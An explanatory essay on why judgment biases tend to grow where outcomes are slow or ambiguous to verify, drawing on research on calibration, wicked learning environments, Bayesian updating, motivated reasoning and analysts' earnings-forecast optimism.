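# Why judgment biases grow larger where outcomes are hardest to verify

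## What does it mean for a bias to grow as outcomes get harder to verify?

Professionals differ greatly in how soon and how clearly they learn whether their judgments were right. A weather forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain for tomorrow knows by the following night whether it rained. An executive who commits a company to a ten-year strategy may never know whether the choice was right, because by the time the results come in, the market has changed and nobody can say what the rejected strategy would have earned. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, treat this difference in feedback as one of the main reasons why some experts deserve the trust that people place in them and others do not.

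People in the executive's position may make more mistakes, and those mistakes may also lean more heavily in one direction as the truth gets harder to establish. Testing this idea requires separate terms for the kinds of error that people usually lump together as "bad judgment."

### Bias, noise and calibration

Suppose a bridge takes 100 weeks to build. That figure is the ground truth, the correct answer used to score a judgment. Before work starts, five engineers at one firm estimate 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82 weeks. Five engineers at another firm estimate 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140.

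The first firm has a bias of 20 weeks. Its estimates are all too short, and a sixth engineer from the same office would probably also guess too short. The second firm's estimates average 100, so they have no bias, but they have a lot of noise, which is error that scatters in both directions. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* (2021), illustrate the difference with teams at a shooting arcade. A bent gunsight puts every shot to the same side of the bull's-eye, while poor marksmen scatter their shots around it.

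The average of the engineers' squared errors equals the square of the bias plus the variance (the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean). This is 400 + 2 = 402 for the first firm and 0 + 800 = 800 for the second. A client who can ask only one engineer therefore does better, on average, with the first firm, but a client who can take the mean of all five estimates does better with the second. Averaging independent judgments reduces the noise but not the bias, so the first firm's mean would still be about 20 weeks short if it employed fifty engineers.

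Many judgments are stated as probabilities, which are usually assessed by their calibration, or how closely they match the frequency of the outcomes. If a forecaster says "90%" a hundred times and the event happens ninety times, the forecaster is well calibrated. If it happens only seventy times, the forecaster is overconfident, meaning that the stated probabilities are closer to 0% or 100% than the record justifies. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who are 90% confident are typically right about 70% of the time. Murphy and Winkler (1977) reported in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that weather forecasters are much better calibrated. However, a forecaster can be well calibrated without being skilled. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide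 whether to carry an umbrella.

### Hard, late and ambiguous

Larrick and Feiler point to two differences to explain why weather forecasters outperform political pundits, the quality of the feedback and the predictability of the events. Feedback can be poor because it is slow, so that few outcomes are known when the next judgment is due, or because it is ambiguous, so that what the judge sees fits a wrong judgment just as well as a right one. People often treat difficulty, delay and ambiguity as the same problem, but in some cases they occur separately.

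| Judgment | How hard it is | When feedback comes | How clear the feedback is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain tomorrow? | Manageable | Within a day | Clear |
| Will this share rise tomorrow? | Close to impossible | Within a day | Clear |
| When will a solar eclipse occur, seventy years from now? | Easy for an astronomer | After seventy years | Clear |
| Was this the right emergency treatment? | Varies | Partly within hours | Ambiguous: later treatment and the patient's behaviour also affect recovery |
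| Is this the right ten-year strategy? | Hard | After a decade, if ever | Ambiguous |

Share traders get excellent feedback but still cannot learn to predict prices, because any public information that would help is already reflected in them. Feedback also isn't always necessary, since astronomers can make accurate predictions without receiving any in their lifetimes.

Outside such simple cases, difficulty, delay and ambiguity tend to occur together, and delay can create ambiguity by giving other causes time to interfere. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made a series of decisions alongside AI agents and saw the results late. Participants had trouble working out which of their earlier decisions had caused a failure, and corrected themselves weakly or incompletely. So if strategists are more biased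 than weather forecasters, we can't tell from that alone whether difficulty, delay or ambiguity is responsible.

Being hard to verify is also different from being hard to do. A task is hard to verify when nobody can check its result easily and reliably at the time someone has to judge it. Cracking a safe is hard, but anyone can see whether the door is open. A plausible ten-year strategy is fairly easy to write but hard to check.

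### Kind and wicked learning environments

In 2001, the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if feedback is accurate, plentiful and connects outcomes to the relevant judgments or actions, and "wicked" if feedback is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) illustrates the wicked kind with the physician Lewis Thomas's story about a doctor in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century, who was known for spotting typhoid fever before anyone else could. The doctor believed that the look of the tongue revealed the disease, so he went from patient to patient feeling tongues and predicting who would fall ill. He was always right, because he was spreading the disease himself. Thomas called him "a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary". The retelling in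 *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) includes the detail that he did not wash his hands between patients.

The doctor got steady feedback, and every case seemed to confirm his skill. But one would expect to see patients with typhoid whether he could diagnose it from their tongues or was infecting them himself. In the terms above, his feedback was ambiguous, and he took it as clear.

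Hogarth and colleagues explain why more experience does not always correct a bias by separating the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they apply what they learned. Suppose a personnel manager uses a test to select job candidates. If the test predicts performance imperfectly for many unrelated reasons, the cases the manager has seen differ from future cases only by chance, and seeing more cases gives a better picture. But suppose the manager hires only people who score above 10, and the company gives them excellent mentors. The manager then never sees how low scorers would have done, and sees high scorers do better than the test alone would justify. Because this mismatch is systematic, hiring another thousand people under the same rule will make the manager more confident in the test but no more accurate about how well it predicts performance.

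This distinction is close to the one between noise and bias, but it applies to the evidence behind judgments rather than to the judgments themselves. "Wicked" also does not mean "difficult". Hogarth and colleagues note that people can predict worse in a kind environment with enough random error than in some wicked ones. They sort environments into types for convenience but accept that kindness and wickedness are matters of degree, as they must be if bias is to grow with them.

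### What the claim says

The claim is that, among similar judgments, the average bias is larger in settings where people find out later, less clearly or never whether they were right. The reasoning is that people can correct a bias only if something reveals it to them.

The claim is that biases are larger where outcomes are harder to verify. It does not require biases to grow over time, so a doctor in a wicked environment may be exactly as biased after thirty years as after one. It need not hold for every bias, and it does not imply that judgments scatter more when verification is poor, though they may. The distinction between bias and inaccuracy matters most, because nearly everyone agrees that the distant future is harder to predict than next week. If forecasts for 25 years ahead miss by more than forecasts for five years ahead, but are too high as much as they are too low, they don't support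 the claim.

Any such comparison also needs a common scale. Two calibration gaps in percentage points can be compared, at least roughly, but a 20-week error on a bridge project can't be compared directly with a one-point error on an examiner's ten-point scale.

### The measuring problem

Bias is a distance from the truth, so measuring it requires some version of the truth, which is hard to get in the cases this claim concerns. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the problem with shooting targets seen from the back, where no bull's-eye is visible. An observer can still see which teams scatter their shots, but not whether a tight cluster sits on the bull's-eye or well to the left of it. Similarly, a client comparing the two engineering firms before the bridge opens would notice the disagreement within the second firm, and might well mistake the agreement within the first for competence.

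Researchers have therefore measured bias least in the settings where the claim predicts it is largest. The absence of recorded bias in those settings is not evidence that judgments there are unbiased or that the claim is true.

*How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes why it was hard to learn from old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Forecasters in 1964 expected "reliable" weather forecasts to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. A 1967 forecast gave a precise figure, about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over by 2000, but the two available sources for the real number disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Most forecasters attached no probabilities to their statements, so their calibration could not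 be tested. As far as the review could establish, the organisers of even the best-known forecasting exercises never went back to check the results.

Sometimes a judgment removes the chance of finding out whether it was right. When doctors expect a comatose patient not to recover after cardiac arrest, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, which seems to confirm the prognosis. If the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake, and *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* addresses this problem. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,391 patients at one centre. Of these, 1,431 (59.8%) died after withdrawal of life support, or died of organ failure or a further arrest when doctors might already have been holding back treatment. Thirty-eight specialists reviewed these cases. In 913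 of them, at least one reviewer put the chance of recovery with continued treatment at 1% or more, and in 227 every reviewer did. The reviewers knew that the patients had died, and their estimates are also judgments, so the figures indicate how much is unknown, not how often the original doctors were wrong.

### Three ways round it

The most direct remedy is to wait for the outcome. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) did this for the coma problem in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*. They followed 101 patients in eight German hospitals whose life support had continued for at least the first four weeks, and checked their condition after a year. A third had a good outcome, but nobody with two or more unfavourable test results in the first 14 days did, which supports combining tests. The method leaves out patients whose doctors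 withdrew treatment early, although those patients' test results resembled those of patients who did badly.

Some forecasts take decades to check. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 round also covered which borders would change. The last of these predictions came due in 2022, and some companion questions about nuclear war run until 2097. The paper measures error with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it does not. Error rose with the time horizon on both topics, 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.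 Yet forecasters were well calibrated when the three horizons were pooled, with stated probabilities typically around five percentage points from the observed frequencies. They overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated border changes, though the underestimate was statistically clear at 5 years but not at 10 or 25.

These results show more error at longer range but no obvious growth in bias, which isn't what we would expect if the claim were true. But the evidence is weak, because only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, few of the events occurred, and 65% of all answers were zero, partly because the scale moved in steps of ten percentage points.

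Researchers who cannot wait for the outcome can compare judges who have information that might sway them with judges who do not. Hiding such information is called blinding, and the comparison works even when nobody knows the right answer. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports a similar comparison, in which supervisors of trainee doctors scored written cases. The diagnostic work was identical, but the diagnosis turned out to be right in one version and wrong in the other. Scores were about one point lower out of ten when it was wrong. The correct score was the same for both versions, so at least one set of scores must have been off by half a point or more on average. The comparison cannot reveal a bias that affects both sets equally, such as supervisors being too generous to all trainees, because it cancels out when one set of scores is subtracted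 from the other.

The remaining approach is to compare judgments with a statistical benchmark. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate who read fluently at age four. Asked to guess her grade average, most people choose one as impressive as her early reading. The link between early reading and university grades is too weak to justify that, so such guesses will be too high on average, and one can say so before seeing any grades. Benchmarks can also expose faulty arithmetic about risk. Someone who believes that each year carries an independent 1% chance of nuclear war should put the chance of at least one war in a century at 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Tetlock and colleagues describe two tempting shortcuts, adding the yearly risks (which gives 100%) and averaging them (which gives 1%). One can show that both are wrong without waiting to see whether a war occurs.

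But a benchmark is only as accurate as its inputs. The 63.4% is calculated from a yearly risk of 1%, and if the true risk is a tenth of that, a forecaster who does the arithmetic correctly will still be far too pessimistic. Benchmarks drawn from past cases have a similar weakness, since they are valid only if the new case is comparable to the old ones, which may be doubtful for a ten-year strategy in a changing market.

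## Why would slow or ambiguous feedback enlarge a bias?

A biased judge who sees how things turn out will usually become less biased. The size of the reduction depends on how many outcomes the judge sees and how much each one reveals, and it can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Even a judge who reasons perfectly keeps part of the bias.

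### How much of a bias survives the evidence

An engineer believes that bridges of a certain type take 90 weeks to build on average. The true average is 100, so the belief has a bias, b, of 10 weeks. The variance t² measures the engineer's uncertainty about the average. If t is 5, the engineer is about 95% sure that the true average lies between 80 and 100 weeks. Each finished bridge provides feedback, but weather, strikes and bad soil make building times vary around 100 weeks, with a variance of s².

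If both uncertainties follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, Bayes' rule tells the engineer to average the old belief with the outcomes, weighting each by one over its variance. The old belief gets a weight of 1/t², and n finished bridges together get n/s². As a share of the total, the old belief's weight is

(1/t²) ÷ (1/t² + n/s²) = s² ÷ (s² + n·t²)

The finished bridges take 100 weeks on average, so they add no bias of their own. What is left of the original bias, on average, is

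remaining bias = b·s² ÷ (s² + n·t²)

With b = 10 and t = 5, this gives the following figures in weeks.

| Outcomes seen (n) | Bias left when s = 10 | Bias left when s = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 6.4 |
| 180 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

Slow feedback reduces n, the number of outcomes a person can learn from. A weather forecaster sees twenty outcomes in three weeks, while an executive who commits a company to successive ten-year strategies sees perhaps four in a career. Ambiguous feedback increases s, the noise in each outcome. If s triples, an engineer needs nine times as many outcomes to get the same correction, so 180 bridges with noisy feedback leave the same bias as twenty with clear feedback.

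The engineer's bias survives because the evidence that would remove it has not arrived, not because of a mistake in reasoning. With no evidence at all, it stays at 10 weeks. Poor feedback of this sort preserves a bias without increasing it, so it can explain why strategists are more biased than weather forecasters only if both started out biased.

By the same formula, overconfidence slows the correction of a bias. If the engineer had been less sure of the 90 weeks, with t = 10, a single outcome with s = 10 would have cut the bias to 5, compared with only 9.6 for t = 2. People who are surest of a wrong belief therefore need good feedback most.

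All this assumes that the outcomes scatter evenly around the truth. Now let contractors report a bridge as finished when the first cars cross it, five weeks before the work is really done. Every report then leans by the same amount, c = 5, in the same direction as the engineer's own bias. The remaining bias becomes

(b·s² + c·n·t²) ÷ (s² + n·t²)

With s = 10, twenty reports leave a bias of 5.8 weeks instead of 1.7. As more reports come in, the bias approaches 5 weeks but never falls below it. The same reports would draw an engineer who had started with the correct average of 100 weeks towards 95, creating a bias that was not there before.

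### Missing and self-fulfilling feedback

People's actions often bias the feedback they get on their judgments. In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth asked why people are so confident in judgments that research had repeatedly found to be poor. Their answer begins with the fact that many judgments lead to an action, and the action determines which outcomes anyone sees. This is why the personnel manager described earlier never found out how low scorers would have done.

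In an invented example, a manager interviews 100 applicants, 60 of whom would do the job well without help. The interviews don't predict who will do well, so only 12 of the 20 people the manager hires would succeed unaided. But the company gives new staff good mentors, who raise the success rate from 60% to 80%, so 16 of the 20 succeed and the manager sees a record of 16 correct choices out of 20. That record leaves out the 80 rejected applicants, 48 of whom would also have done well. Based on how all 100 applicants would have done unaided, the manager was right about 12 of those hired and 32 of those rejected, a total of 44, which is slightly below the 50 expected from tossing a coin.

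Einhorn and Hogarth combined several sources of the flattering record in a formal model. One is the base rate, the share of applicants who would succeed whoever chose them. Another is the treatment effect, here the 20 percentage points added by mentoring. The selection ratio, the share of applicants the manager accepts, also matters. If the manager has even a little skill, accepting fewer applicants raises the success rate among those hired. In their later review, *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), they reported that the model produced lasting overconfidence in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions.

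People seldom allow for the cases they do not see. Einhorn and Hogarth noted that people tend to remember how often something happened and neglect how often it did not, because tracking both takes more attention and memory. Hogarth and colleagues add that even someone who knows that cases are missing may have no good way to correct for them. The manager might suspect that some rejected applicants would have done well, but could not tell from the records whether there were five or fifty.

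Missing feedback can also turn noise into bias. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever went badly the first time and so never find out whether they were merely unlucky. Suppose many managers try a new process that is exactly as good as the old one. The first trial is equally likely to come out 10 points better or 10 points worse, and each manager takes the result at face value. Managers who got a good result keep using the process and eventually learn that it is no better than the old one, while those who got a bad result drop it and go on believing it is 10 points worse. The average belief ends up 5 points too low, although the trials were unbiased. The effect should therefore lead people to underrate things they have given up.

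Finding out the truth in such cases usually means giving something up. *Behavioral Decision Theory* gives the example of a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and gives them better service. They do tip well, but perhaps because of the service. He could test his judgment by serving some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, but if his judgment is good, he will lose tips. Even a waiter who understands the problem may therefore prefer not to know. A doctor might have to withhold a treatment to test a prognosis, and the risk to the patient may be far too great to justify the test.

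### Reading ambiguous evidence as support

The judges described so far interpret each outcome correctly, but people may also let their existing beliefs decide what an unclear outcome means. In the first formal model of this, published by Rabin and Schrag in 1999, a person has a fixed probability of misreading evidence against a current belief as evidence for it. Someone who does so often enough can end up nearly certain of something false. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) offered a reason for this misreading in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*. People have to interpret an unclear event when it occurs, and later remember the interpretation but forget that the event was unclear.

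Their main example can be illustrated with two doctors who are trying to learn whether a drug works, which it does. The first doctor starts out thinking there is a 75% chance that it works, or odds of 3 to 1 in favour. The second starts at 25%, or 3 to 1 against. They watch the same patients. A clear result is correct two-thirds of the time, so each clear success doubles the odds that the drug works and each clear failure halves them. Half of all results are ambiguous and should leave the odds unchanged.

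The first patient clearly recovers. The first doctor's odds rise to 6 to 1 in favour, and the second doctor's improve to 3 to 2 against. The next patient's result is ambiguous. The first doctor thinks the drug probably works, so counts the case as a success and moves to 12 to 1 in favour. The second doctor still thinks the drug probably doesn't work, so counts the same case as a failure and returns to the original 3 to 1 against.

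Altogether the doctors see three clear successes, two clear failures and five ambiguous results. If they ignored the ambiguous results, they would count one more success than failure. The first doctor should therefore end up 86% sure that the drug works, and the second should move from 25% to 40%. Instead, the first doctor counts the ambiguous results as successes, which makes eight successes and two failures, and ends up more than 99% sure. The second counts them as failures, which makes three successes and seven failures, and now gives the drug only a 2% chance, even though the clear results slightly favoured it.

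Whether the second doctor ever recovers depends on how much of the evidence is ambiguous. Fryer and colleagues call the share of ambiguous signals π, and the chance that a clear signal points to the truth p. A person who holds the wrong belief misfiles all the ambiguous signals, π, and correctly files the misleading part of the clear ones, (1 − π)(1 − p), on the same side. If these add up to more than half of all signals, the remembered evidence keeps favouring the wrong answer. That happens when

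π > (p − ½) ÷ p

With p = ⅔, the threshold is one quarter, so both doctors eventually learn the truth if fewer than a quarter of results are ambiguous. When half are ambiguous, two-thirds of the second doctor's remembered cases are failures, the same share a doctor would see if every result were clear and the drug didn't work. Seeing more patients therefore makes the second doctor surer of the wrong answer. If clear results are right 90% of the time, the threshold rises only to 44%, and above it a wrong belief can still become permanent.

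Fryer and colleagues also worked out a version for quantities such as the length of a bridge project. The person first pulls each new figure towards their current belief, then averages the belief with the altered figure, so the old belief counts twice. The researchers' benchmark for a rational person is the weight derived above, s² ÷ (s² + n·t²), which falls towards zero as outcomes accumulate. For someone who counts the old belief twice, the weight never falls below s² ÷ (s² + t²). An engineer with a starting bias of 10 weeks and t = 5 therefore keeps a bias of at least 8 weeks when s = 10, and at least 9.7 when s = 30, however many bridges they see. A rational engineer's bias would fall to those levels after a single bridge.

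A doctor who has to treat an unclear case today does best to go with the likelier explanation, but the harm comes from later counting that guess as an observation. Fryer and colleagues show that people who expect to face many similar cases can do almost as well as if they had known the truth all along, by interpreting unclear cases at random for a while and relying on their beliefs only later. They also point out that the beliefs of people who must often commit to an interpretation should diverge faster than those of people who can leave unclear cases open.

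The evidence that people interpret unclear information as support for what they already believe is mixed. In an online study, Fryer and colleagues gave 608 people six research summaries on whether the death penalty deters murder and six on whether human activity causes warming. People read the summaries as somewhat more favourable to their existing beliefs. On a scale from −8 to 8, people at opposite ends of the belief scale rated the same summary about one to two points apart. More than half the participants moved further from the average opinion on at least one topic, but only a third did so on each topic taken separately, and some would have moved outwards because people's answers vary when they are asked the same question twice. Prior beliefs also affected ratings of the unclear summaries no more than ratings of the clear ones, although the theory depends on ambiguity. Fryer and colleagues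 caution that a point near the middle of the scale may not mean the same as a point near the end. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, found support for the idea that clients of financial advisers use unclear signals to confirm their first impressions.

### Room for the answer one wants

The engineer, the manager and the doctors could all have been trying to get the right answer. People making judgments often also want a particular answer, because it would please a client, win a contract or spare them from admitting a mistake. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argued that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can construct "seemingly reasonable justifications" for them. The evidence therefore limits how far their judgment can shift toward the answer they want.

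In *Elastic Justification*, Hsee (1996) distinguished considerations that people think they should take into account from those they want to take into account but know they shouldn't. An employer choosing between two candidates should consider their qualifications and ignore that one is a friend. Hsee proposed that friendship, or any other improper consideration, has more influence when the qualifications are ambiguous, or "elastic", because the employer can then interpret them in the friend's favor. Two studies in different contexts found this effect.

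The idea implies that the available evidence limits how biased an estimate for a bridge can be. Suppose a bridge will take 100 weeks to build, but the estimator wants to promise less because the firm wants the contract. If records of similar projects support anything from 95 to 105 weeks, the estimator can plausibly promise 95, a bias of 5 weeks. If the records support anything from 70 to 130, the same wish can produce a bias of 30 weeks.

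Hsee suggested that people may justify their judgments mainly to themselves. If so, the effect can occur without anyone lying, and even when no client or superior will read the judgment. A judge's sincerity would then be poor evidence that the judgment is unbiased.

Other people's expectations can have a similar effect on someone who has no preference about the answer. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, modelled news outlets that want a reputation for accuracy. Readers who cannot check a story judge it partly by whether it fits what they already believe, so an outlet can improve its reputation by telling them what they expect to hear, even when that is less accurate.

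A simplified example shows how strong the incentive is. Readers think a claim is 80% likely to be true. They also think that half of all outlets always get the facts right and the other half toss a coin, and they do not suspect anyone of slanting the news. If an outlet reports that the claim is true, readers raise the chance that it is a good outlet from 50% to 62%. If it reports that the claim is false, they lower that chance to 29%. If the truth later comes out, the chance rises to 67% for an outlet that was right and falls to zero for one that was wrong.

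With these numbers, an outlet that knows the claim is false can expect a better reputation from slanting the story if the chance of exposure is below about one in three, and from reporting honestly if the chance is higher. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model also predicts less bias when readers get independent evidence about what happened, and they found that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias. According to Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006), the theory predicts more bias in stories whose outcomes take a long time to emerge, such as reports from a foreign war, than in weather forecasts or sports scores.

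The same reasoning applies to anyone whose reputation depends on people who can't check the work. A consultant who tells a board that its favourite strategy will fail takes an immediate risk, while endorsing the strategy is risky only if it fails soon and clearly enough for someone to blame the advice.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Each of these mechanisms would produce larger biases where feedback is poor, so that pattern alone cannot show which of them is responsible. The mechanisms differ in what would remove the bias.

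| Why the bias survives | Would more outcomes of the same kind cure it? | Would rewarding accuracy cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes are few or noisy | Yes, though slowly if they are noisy | No, unless the reward pays for collecting more outcomes |
| The judge's actions hide or change the outcomes | No, and confidence may grow | No, unless the reward pays for testing the judgment |
| The judge reads ambiguous evidence as support | Only if enough of it is clear | Probably not, unless it makes the judge leave unclear cases open |
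| The judge wants a particular answer | Only as far as they narrow the range of defensible answers | Partly, if someone can score the answer |
| An audience rewards the expected answer | Only if the audience sees them | Yes, if the truth is likely to come out |

One test compares beginners with veterans. If the only problem is that outcomes are scarce, veterans should be at least a little less biased than beginners. If veterans' own decisions filter the feedback they get, or if they misclassify ambiguous cases, they can be both more biased and more confident than beginners. Another test compares judges who have a stake in the answer with judges who have none. A preference for one answer should bias only the judges with a stake, while scarce outcomes should affect both groups alike. Neither comparison is conclusive, since veterans may have lasted because they were good, and people with a stake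 often know more about the case. Experiments that change the feedback but keep the task the same can give stronger evidence.

Accuracy is hardest to reward where feedback is slow or ambiguous. Kunda argued that people who want to be accurate make more use of the methods they consider most appropriate, so paying for accuracy could reduce a bias that comes from wanting a particular answer. But an employer can pay for accuracy only after finding out who was accurate. If a ten-year strategy has no clear result, the employer has to reward something else, such as a persuasive argument or agreement with colleagues, and people can earn those rewards by sharing the bias of whoever gives them.

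## What does finance show?

Finance is a good place to test the claim because judgments can usually be checked against outcomes eventually. Companies publish their earnings, and even an investment fund whose holdings nobody can value today has to sell them one day. Researchers can therefore compare the accuracy of judgments that are checked early with that of similar judgments checked late.

### The prediction

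In *Investor Psychology and Asset Pricing* (2001), Hirshleifer argued that misperceptions are probably worst when information is sparse and arrives slowly. Mistakes should then be largest in what he called the "dusty, idiosyncratic corners of the market place", such as the shares of small companies that few people follow.

He also gave reasons for doubt. An investor who misjudges many unrelated companies will lose money on most of them to better judges, who then have more influence on prices. Widespread errors about obscure companies can therefore persist only if almost everyone shares the bias. Investors also pick up mistakes from one another. If that is the main source of error, the largest mistakes may concern the market as a whole and a few famous shares, about which information is plentiful.

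Share prices alone cannot show whether investors' biases are larger where outcomes are harder to verify. Several pricing patterns that look like mistakes are strongest among small companies, but small companies' shares are also harder to trade, so mistakes of ordinary size may last longer there. Zhu and Shen (2025) concluded in *Investor Sentiment, Limits to Arbitrage, and Hard-to-Value Stocks* that mispricing requires both investors who are too hopeful or too gloomy and something that makes it costly or risky for better-informed traders to bet against them. A badly mispriced share is therefore weak evidence that the people who bought it were unusually biased. Stronger evidence has to come from the behaviour of individual investors.

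### Private investors and hard-to-value shares

Kumar (2009), in *Hard-to-Value Stocks, Behavioral Biases, and Informed Trading*, used data on individual investors to test whether they make larger mistakes when a share's value is more uncertain. He used several measures of uncertainty and of bias, and found that biases were stronger in shares that were harder to value and when the market as a whole was more uncertain. *When are behavioral biases most pronounced* (2006), a blog post about an early draft of the study, lists among the biases overconfidence and the disposition effect, which is the tendency to sell shares that have gained value and hold on to those that have lost it. The post gives high unemployment and large average swings in share prices as the study's signs of an uncertain market.

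Shareholders can check the price every day, so their feedback is fast, but it is also noisy, especially for volatile shares. Suppose an investor's picks trail the market by an average of two percentage points a year. If the yearly return on a typical pick differs from the market's by about 20 points (one standard deviation), the investor needs about 400 independent picks before the shortfall is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real effect from bad luck. If the typical difference is 60 points, the investor needs 3,600 picks, and few private investors will ever make that many. The learning formula gives the same ninefold increase when noise triples.

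Kumar concluded that uncertainty amplifies investors' biases, but his draft also raised the possibility that hard-to-value shares attract people who are already more biased. *The Retail Habitat* makes this more plausible. It argues that private investors tend to trade hard-to-value shares, whose market value depends only weakly on how the business is doing now. If the most overconfident of these investors prefer such shares, trades in them will show more bias even if the difficulty of valuing them doesn't affect anyone's judgment.

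The results for uncertain markets help a little here, because a recession makes most companies harder to value at once. A difference between good and bad years therefore cannot come merely from some investors preferring shares that are hard to value. But a recession may also change who trades. If cautious investors stop trading and confident ones carry on, average overconfidence among active traders will rise even though nobody has become more confident.

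Kumar also found more informed trading in the shares where private investors showed the strongest biases. He took this to mean that better-informed investors were trying to profit from those investors' mistakes. But inside knowledge is also worth more where public information is scarce, so informed traders might choose the same shares even if everyone else were unbiased.

Companies' trades in their own shares can help tell these explanations apart, since managers may be acting on private information or may think the market has mispriced the shares. According to a summary by the Society for Financial Studies, Ben-David, Kim, Moussawi and Roulstone expected insiders to have more profitable opportunities where the information needed to value a company was more ambiguous. Companies tended to trade against recent price movements, which fits correcting a mispricing better than exploiting private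 information. Their trades also did better in hard-to-value shares than in easy-to-value ones, but only until about 2002.

### Analysts' earnings forecasts

Earnings forecasts are easier to check than share valuations, because nobody can be sure what a share was really worth on a given day. Analysts predict a company's profit per share for a given quarter or year, and the company later publishes the figure. Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, compared forecasts with results from 1986 to 2019 at five horizons, using more than a million observations at each. Analysts were too optimistic on average at all five.

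| Horizon | Average forecast per share | Average actual earnings per share | Average overestimate | Overestimate as a share of actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $0.319 | $0.291 | $0.028 | 10% |
| Two quarters | $0.376 | $0.323 | $0.053 | 16% |
| Three quarters | $0.413 | $0.341 | $0.072 | 21% |
| One year | $1.320 | $1.167 | $0.154 | 13% |
| Two years | $1.771 | $1.387 | $0.384 | 28% |

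The last two rows cover a whole year's earnings and the others a single quarter's, so the percentages are easier to compare than the dollar amounts. The percentages rise with the horizon, except that the one-year figure is lower than the three-quarter one. This is probably because the "one-year" forecasts are for the current financial year and analysts keep updating them until it ends, by which time the company has reported most of its quarters.

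The bias also grew faster than the noise. By van Binsbergen and colleagues' figures, bias accounted for about 1% of the average squared error at a horizon of one quarter and about 7% at two years. Noise made up most of the error at every horizon, but the share from upward bias grew, as the claim predicts.

The same pattern appears in forecasts for a single financial year as the end of that year approaches. In the database behind the study, the average forecast was about 42 cents a share too high 22 months before the year ended, 28 cents at 11 months, 17 cents at five months and 7 cents at the end of the year. Far fewer companies had forecasts at 22 months than at the end, so some of the decline may come from changes in which companies were included. But analysts do revise their forecasts downwards on average, a habit known as "walking down".

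### Why the optimism survives

Poor feedback is an unconvincing explanation for this optimism. An analyst who covers fifteen companies gets fifteen clear answers a year. Answers to two-year forecasts come later, but an analyst still gets hundreds of them in a long career. According to the learning formula, an honest mistake should shrink a great deal under those conditions. Van Binsbergen and colleagues also describe it as common knowledge that these forecasts are too high on average, though they take no position on the cause.

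Analysts may be optimistic because it benefits them. A company's managers may be more willing to talk to an analyst who expects good results, and the analyst's employer may want the company's business. These incentives would also explain why the bias grows with the horizon. An inflated forecast for next month will soon embarrass the analyst, but one for the year after next can please the managers now, and the analyst can quietly lower it before anyone checks it. If so, the delay matters because it reduces the risk of embarrassment, not because it keeps analysts from learning, and more feedback would do little to reduce the bias.

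Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki proposed a version of this explanation in 2004. As van Binsbergen and colleagues summarise it, analysts start with high forecasts and gradually lower them until they are slightly too low, so that the company can beat expectations and then sell new shares on the good news. Van Binsbergen and colleagues instead found that companies sold most new shares when forecasts were most inflated, long before the companies reported their results. The fifth of companies with the most optimistic forecasts increased their number of shares by about 6.5% a year, compared with 0.6% for the fifth with the least optimistic. Managers apparently knew that expectations were too high and took advantage of them.

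The average forecast can also be too high because pessimistic analysts stay silent. Scherbina, whose work van Binsbergen and colleagues cite, found that results were more often disappointing when more analysts had stopped revising their forecasts, which suggests that some keep bad news to themselves. Suppose five analysts expect earnings of $1.20 a share, five expect $0.80, and the true figure is $1.00. If three of the pessimists don't publish, the average published forecast is about $1.09, even though every published forecast is honest.

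Not every study finds optimism. Analysts in the sample used by *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018) tended to underestimate earnings. That could reflect the final step of the pattern Richardson and colleagues describe, but it could also result from how the average is taken. If nine of ten companies beat their forecasts by one cent and the tenth misses by 30 cents, nine forecasts are too low, but the average forecast is 2.1 cents too high. The direction of the bias near the announcement is therefore less certain than the large overestimate two years ahead.

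### A machine as the unbiased forecaster

Researchers can measure the bias in an earnings forecast against actual earnings only after the company reports them. To estimate the bias at the time of the forecast, van Binsbergen and colleagues built a statistical benchmark with a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

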